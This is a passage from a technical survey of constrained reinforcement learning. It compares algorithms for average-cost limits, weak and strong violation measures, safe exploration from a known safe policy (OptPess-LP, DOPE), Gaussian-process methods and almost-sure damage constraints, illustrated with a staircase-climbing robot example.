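| Work | Class of MDP | Regret | Violation | Efficient to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
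| Chen and colleagues | ergodic | √T | constant | yes |
| Chen and colleagues | weakly communicating | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | yes |
| Chen and colleagues | weakly communicating | √T | √T | no |
| Yu, Baek and Lee | weakly communicating, linear in known features | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | yes |
| Yu, Bae and Lee | weakly communicating | √T | √T | yes |

Yu, Baek and Lee also proved that the right penalty gives the correct optimal value in every weakly communicating MDP with a feasible policy. This needed proof because the long-run frequencies that memoryless policies can achieve do not form a convex set. In the two-state example, the even split between staying in state 1 and staying in state 2 is missing from this set. They showed that only boundary points can be missing, so the best achievable value is unaffected.

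Their algorithm adjusts the penalty after each block of steps, which changes the reward the learner is planning for and slows learning to T^(2/3). Yu, Bae and Lee avoid these adjustments by adding the accumulated violation z to the state. The learner subtracts from each step's reward the increase in a fixed function Φ(z), which is 0 while z is negative. Its slope rises steadily to 2/ζ as z grows from 0 to √T, and then stays constant. Further violations are therefore penalized more heavily as z grows, although the reward function never changes. Over the whole run, these deductions add up to Φ at the final value of z, so a learner that does well on the modified reward cannot have a large final violation.

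This algorithm had lower regret and violation than the method of Yu, Baek and Lee in a simulated chain of states, averaged over ten runs of 32,000 steps. The efficient algorithm of Chen and colleagues earned more reward than the best permitted policy, but only because its violation grew in proportion to time. The new guarantee requires knowing ζ and two bias spans of an optimal policy in advance, and assumes that an optimal memoryless policy exists. Safe steps can offset earlier unsafe ones in its violation total.

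### ACPO: average-cost limits with neural networks

None of these algorithms suits a robot with continuous joint angles, whose policy is usually a neural network. Agnihotri, Jain and Luo developed *ACPO* (2023) for such problems. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) presents it as the first practical policy-optimisation algorithm for average-cost limits. ACPO draws on CPO, which improves a policy in small steps while keeping an estimate of discounted cost within a limit, and on ATRPO, which maximises average reward without a cost limit. It uses an approximate line search to choose the size of each update.

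The experiments included Gather, in which a simulated robot collects some objects and avoids others, and two traffic-control tasks, Grid and Bottleneck. The baselines were CPO, its variant PCPO, versions of ATRPO and PPO that use an adjustable penalty, and BVF-PPO, which turns the limit on total cost into a separate constraint for each state.

In the Gather task with a simple point-shaped robot, ACPO at first performed about as well as CPO and PCPO. It eventually earned 52.5% more average reward than CPO and 36.1% more than PCPO, and its cost stayed almost exactly at the limit. In Grid and Bottleneck, ACPO also earned more reward than both, but it violated the limit more often than in Gather. The penalty-based versions of ATRPO and PPO gave unsatisfactory results.

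CPO and PCPO are designed for discounted totals, so scoring them on average reward gives ACPO an advantage. The comparison still matters to a designer who cares about the average. The violations in the traffic tasks show that ACPO does not guarantee compliance in complex environments.

### Which harms can be averaged?

An average-cost limit suits harms that build up gradually and that the system can recover from, such as wear, energy use, emissions and minor faults. Yu, Bae and Lee give the example of a wireless transmitter that minimises average power while limiting average delay. No single delayed message matters much, and the transmitter has no natural final step.

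The robot that climbs back also fits this description. A limit of 0.005 allows it one fall per 200 steps on average. The best policy takes the short route on about 85% of trips and earns 0.29 per step, compared with 0.09 on the long route alone. The policy makes a new choice on each trip, so every robot meets the limit over its own run.

A limit on long-run average cost is dangerous if a fall destroys the robot and the designer assigns a cost only to the fall itself, because a single fall adds nothing to the long-run average. Assigning a cost to every step after the fall corrects this, but it turns the limit back into one on the probability of ever falling.

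The long-run average can also be unsuitable for recoverable harms, because it doesn't reflect when they occur. A factory that emits one unit per step for its first million steps and nothing afterwards has a long-run average of zero, even though the early emissions harmed people who lived nearby. If the harm in each month matters, the designer needs a limit for each month.

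## Can the agent avoid violations while it is still learning?

Suppose a machine has two unlabelled buttons, one that starts it and one that destroys it. If an agent first presses the left button with probability q and the right one otherwise, it destroys the machine with probability q if the left button is the fatal one, and 1 − q if the right one is. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. No algorithm can do better, because the agent has no data before its first press. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) likewise note in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that, without further assumptions, an agent in a constrained MDP cannot know that an action is unsafe until it has tried it.

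Several kinds of prior knowledge help, including knowledge of a safe policy. If the agent knows that a third button is harmless, it can press only that button and stay safe, but it then learns nothing about the others. If the designer tolerates a 1% risk, the agent can also press an unknown button with probability 0.01, which stays within the limit even if that button is certain to be fatal. The safety margin, which is the gap between the limit and the known policy's risk, determines how fast the agent can explore.

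Smooth dynamics help when actions lie on a scale, such as the settings of a dial. If a small turn changes the outcome only slightly, the agent can turn the dial in small steps and stop before the danger. A warning signal, such as a sensor that detects a dangerous tilt before a robot falls, lets the agent recognise a bad action without suffering the harm.

### Two ways to count violations

Let L be the limit on expected cost per episode and C_k the expected cost of the policy in episode k. Researchers add up violations over K episodes in two ways:

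- weak violation: (C₁ − L) + (C₂ − L) + … + (C_K − L), or 0 if this sum is negative
- strong violation: max(0, C₁ − L) + max(0, C₂ − L) + … + max(0, C_K − L)

In the weak sum, a very safe episode cancels an unsafe one. Suppose the staircase robot may fall on at most 1% of trips, and it alternates between the short route, which has a 2% risk of a fall, and the long route, which has none. After 10,000 trips, its weak violation is 0 and its strong violation is 50.

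This robot falls 100 times on average, the same as a robot that tosses a coin before each trip and has no violation of either kind. Cancellation is therefore harmless if the designer cares only about the total number of falls. It matters if each trip carries a different passenger who was promised a risk of at most 1%, or if the operator may stop training at any time and keep the latest policy. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may cause irreversible harm.

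Regret also has a weak and a strong version, because an unsafe policy can earn more than the best permitted one. In the weak version, this excess can offset losses in other episodes. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026), which studies choosing between several controllers, proves that this offset is at most the strong violation divided by the safety margin.

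Primal-dual algorithms tend to alternate between safe and unsafe policies in this way. In the machine example for discounted cost, the solver chose the risky action in three rounds out of ten. Those rounds were only computed, but an online learner carries out every round in the real environment.

Müller and colleagues damp the oscillation by adding two small terms to the objective, one that rewards random choice of actions and one that discourages extreme penalties. They proved that strong regret and strong violation then grow no faster than K^0.93. This was the first such guarantee for a primal-dual algorithm, but it is weak, because K has to grow about 20,000-fold to halve the guaranteed average violation. In simulations with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, the ordinary algorithm kept violating the constraint, while the new algorithm's oscillations died down. They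 tuned the settings by hand because the settings from the proof help only after many episodes.

Later algorithms have better rates. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that reduces both regret and violation to √K. Its penalty is 0 if the current policy meets the limit under an optimistic estimate, and (H + 1)/ζ otherwise, where H is the episode length.

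Zuo and colleagues keep strong violation nearly constant, but strong regret grows as K^(5/6). Their algorithm, FlexDOME, uses a stricter limit than the real one. The difference between the two limits, called the safety buffer, shrinks as k^(−1/6) in episode k, slowly enough to cover the learner's errors after an initial period. The constant may be large, because the proof allows the worst possible violation in every episode of that period. FlexDOME had almost no violations in the experiments, but the researchers had multiplied the buffer by 10⁻⁵ to avoid excessive caution, so the experiments do not test the version covered by the theorem.

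### Starting from a safe policy

An agent that knows a safe policy can avoid even the initial violations. Suppose the staircase robot knows that the long route is safe but has no information about the short one. It first assumes that the short route always causes a fall, and takes it with probability 0.01. After n attempts, it adds an error margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) to the observed frequency of falls to get an upper estimate u, and can then take the short route with probability 0.01/u. The table uses δ = 0.05 and assumes that the observed frequency is exactly 0.02.

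| Attempts on the short route | Upper estimate of the risk | Permitted share of short trips | Average number of trips so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1% | 0 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 6% | 2,800 |
| 10,000 | 0.034 | 30% | 47,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.021 | 47% | 2.3 million |

The share approaches 50%, its value under the best permitted policy. As long as the upper estimates are correct, no policy used during learning exceeds the limit. The robot still falls about 200 times in the first 47,000 trips. In this literature, "zero violation" means that every policy's expected cost stays within the limit, so accidents can still happen.

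Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, apply the same idea to a whole MDP with unknown transition probabilities. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, receives a safe policy π₀ and its expected cost C₀. Write ζ₀ = L − C₀ for this policy's margin, which is at most ζ. Each episode has four steps:

1. The learner estimates all rewards, costs and transition probabilities. Each state-action pair has an error margin β, which shrinks as 1/√N after N visits.
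2. It adds (1 + HS)β to each estimated cost. This pessimism covers errors in the costs and in the transition probabilities.
3. If the pessimistic cost of π₀ is at least (L + C₀)/2, it runs π₀ again.
4. Otherwise, it considers every policy whose pessimistic cost is at most L. It runs the one with the highest optimistic reward, which includes a bonus for rarely visited pairs.

At first the learner trusts only π₀. As the error margins shrink, more policies pass the test in step 4. The best permitted policy may fail this test for a long time, so the bonus has to be large enough to draw the learner towards it. To find the right size, the proof mixes the best policy with π₀ in the largest proportion that passes the test. The reward lost by mixing is at most proportional to H/ζ₀ times the estimation error, and the bonus has to make up for it. The factor H/ζ₀ therefore also appears in the regret,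 which is at most

H³√(S³AK)/ζ₀,

up to logarithmic factors and a term that does not grow with K.

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, reduced this to

SH³√(AK)/ζ₀,

which is smaller by a factor of √S. Their learner is also optimistic about the transition probabilities: it plans with the most favourable ones that are compatible with the data. The pessimistic costs are high enough to offset this optimism, so with probability at least 1 − 5δ every policy still respects the limit. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tightens the estimates further, but its bonus still contains the factor H/ζ₀.

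Halving ζ₀ doubles these regret bounds and quadruples the time the learner spends using only π₀. For DOPE, this initial phase lasts about S²AH⁴/ζ₀² episodes. With 12 states, two actions, 11 steps per trip and ζ₀ = 0.01, that is about 4 × 10¹⁰ trips before the robot tries anything new. The robot in the table can start exploring on its first trip because it knows that only the choice in the hall matters.

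*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) instead mixes the safe policy into each episode with some probability. The resulting loss is at most the episode length times the sum of these probabilities, so it stays small if the learner can soon rely less on the safe policy.

Bura and colleagues tested DOPE in two small environments, with 20 runs in each. In one, a device streams media and may use a fast connection in at most five of ten steps on average. DOPE and OptPess-LP never exceeded the limit, while an algorithm without pessimism exceeded it by a large amount in total. OptPess-LP used the safe starting policy for so long that its regret kept growing in proportion to time. DOPE explored much sooner, and a more cautious starting policy increased its regret only moderately. But the main starting policy in the streaming test had a margin of four steps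 out of ten, so the results are weak evidence about limits on rare accidents.

### Violations that later episodes pay back

Liu, Zhou and colleagues give a second algorithm for cases where the designer knows that a policy with expected cost C₀ exists, but not which policy it is. Its regret bound has the same leading term as OptPess-LP's, and its total violation stays below a constant however long learning continues. This is weak violation, so later episodes that stay under the cost limit can offset earlier ones that exceeded it.

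The 2026 online algorithm of Liu and colleagues, which also supplied the episode counts for a safe final policy, relies on the same kind of repayment. With enough computation per episode, its bounds are as follows, up to logarithmic factors:

| Requirement on the final policy | Regret after K episodes | Weak violation after K episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed feasibility | √(SAH³K) + small computational errors | √(SAH³K) + εK/2 |
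| Strict feasibility | √(SAH³K) + εK/2 | √(SAH³K) − ζεK/(2H) |

The first term in each bound comes from estimation errors and matches the best possible regret without constraints. Under strict feasibility, the learner's lowered cost limit leaves a margin of ζε/(2H) in every episode, and the accumulated margin eventually exceeds the estimation errors. Setting the last bound to zero gives K = 4SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), which matches the published episode count for a strictly feasible policy up to a constant factor.

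Before that point, the bound on violation rises to SAH⁴/(2ζε). For the staircase robot with ζ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the bound is nearly 18 million falls above the limit, spread over tens of billions of trips. The real number could be far smaller, but the theorem does not rule out a long unsafe period at the start.

### Exploring smooth dynamics

Tables of states and actions do not suit a robot with continuous positions and speeds. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, model such a system with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every input and assumes that similar inputs have similar outcomes. Their theorem requires substantial prior knowledge:

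- The engineer has an approximate model of the dynamics. Its error is a smooth function whose size, in a suitable norm, is at most a known number B.
- At least one policy stays below the cost limit by a fixed margin under every dynamics that this prior knowledge allows.
- Random disturbances are Gaussian, and the model satisfies some further smoothness conditions.

The learner draws many possible versions of the dynamics from the Gaussian process and corrects them as data arrive. In each episode, it chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that meet a slightly tightened cost limit in every version. The policy must also visit situations where the model is still uncertain enough. When no safe policy does, the learner stops exploring and returns the best policy it has found.

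With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the learner runs respects the limit on expected cost, and learning stops after a finite number of episodes. The final policy is within ε of the best one that the learner can reach through an unbroken path of safe policies. A better policy may lie beyond a dangerous region. For example, a car might stop safely before a gap at low speed and clear it safely at high speed, but crash at every speed in between. A safe learner that increases its speed gradually would never discover the jump.

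There must be enough versions for one of them to be close to the truth. The proof requires at least about ln(1/δ) · exp(dB²/2) versions, where d is the number of state variables. With d = 4 and δ = 0.05, this is about 9,000 for B = 2 but more than 10²² for B = 5. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice.

In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the method respected the limit throughout training and came close to the best reward in five runs. A version that checked the limit only in the average model violated it in both tasks. The researchers also trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around a stack of tyres, starting from a dataset of real trips. The car improved its reward and stayed within the safety limit in three runs. This test used an ensemble of neural networks instead of a Gaussian process, so the theorem does not cover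 it.

### Learning from a single failure

A limit on expected cost always permits some accidents. In *Assured RL*, Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) instead study constraints that must hold with probability 1. They argue that the agent needs a damage signal separate from the reward. In the simplest case, this signal is 1 if a step causes damage and 0 otherwise, and the final policy must have no chance of ever causing damage.

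The learner keeps a barrier value for every state-action pair. The value starts at 0 and changes permanently to −∞ once the learner knows that the pair is unsafe. After an action a in state s leads to state s′, the learner marks (s, a) as unsafe if either

- the step caused damage, or
- every action in s′ is already marked.

The second rule extends the marks backwards, so the robot learns to avoid a corridor whose exits are all dangerous. The learner needs no averages or confidence intervals, because a single instance of damage proves that the risk is above zero. The marks do not depend on rewards, so an engineer can add this procedure to Q-learning and similar algorithms. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) shows that the learner finds the correct barrier in finite expected time.

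The agent causes damage at most SA times if damage ends the episode, a perfectly safe policy exists and the agent avoids marked actions whenever it can. This is because there are only SA state-action pairs, and every episode with damage marks at least one new pair. Either the damaging action was unmarked, or the agent had no unmarked action left, in which case an earlier pair in the episode is marked for the first time.

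The staircase robot has to fall only once, after 1/p short trips on average. The number of failures is therefore bounded in every environment, but the last one can come arbitrarily late. This agrees with the proof that "never fail" has no PAC guarantee. Even SA failures may be too many if each one destroys a robot, but they are harmless if the damage signal is an early warning.

The method is also strict, because the staircase robot never uses the short route again after its first fall, even if the designer would accept a 1% risk. If every action carries some risk, the learner eventually marks them all as unsafe. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) relaxes the requirement by allowing up to k units of damage in a run and adding the remaining allowance to the state. A robot that can survive three bumps may then take a risk when it has three left, but must avoid the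 same risk when it has none.

One observation is no longer enough when the signal is a noisy cost instead of a clear yes or no. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) studies a cost limit that applies at every step. If every relevant unsafe action exceeds this limit by at least Δ, the paper's measure of how hard these actions are to identify is at most SAH/Δ². This bound grows as Δ shrinks, so actions that exceed the limit only slightly are the hardest to rule out.

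### The price of safety during learning

DOPE's regret bound also implies that this safe learner's average regret falls below ε after about S²AH⁶/(ε²ζ₀²) episodes. An operator can then pick one of its policies at random and keep it. The online algorithm of Liu and colleagues needs about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes to produce an equally good final policy that stays within the limit, but it may violate the limit while learning.

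If ζ₀ equals ζ, the safe learner's bound is larger by a factor of SH, which is 132 for the staircase robot. Part of this factor may come from the proofs, because Liu and colleagues attribute the extra terms in the two earlier analyses to loosely treating the link between the estimated model and the estimated values.

The need for prior knowledge may be the greater burden. The safe learner needs a policy that respects the limit before it has collected any data, preferably by a wide margin. Halving that margin quadruples the bound on the number of episodes, so a cautious policy with a low reward can be a better starting point than a high-reward policy close to the limit. If the limit is zero, the learner never moves on from its starting policy. An engineer with an accurate simulator doesn't need a safe starting policy, because the robot can fall in simulation while it learns and only the final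 policy has to be safe.
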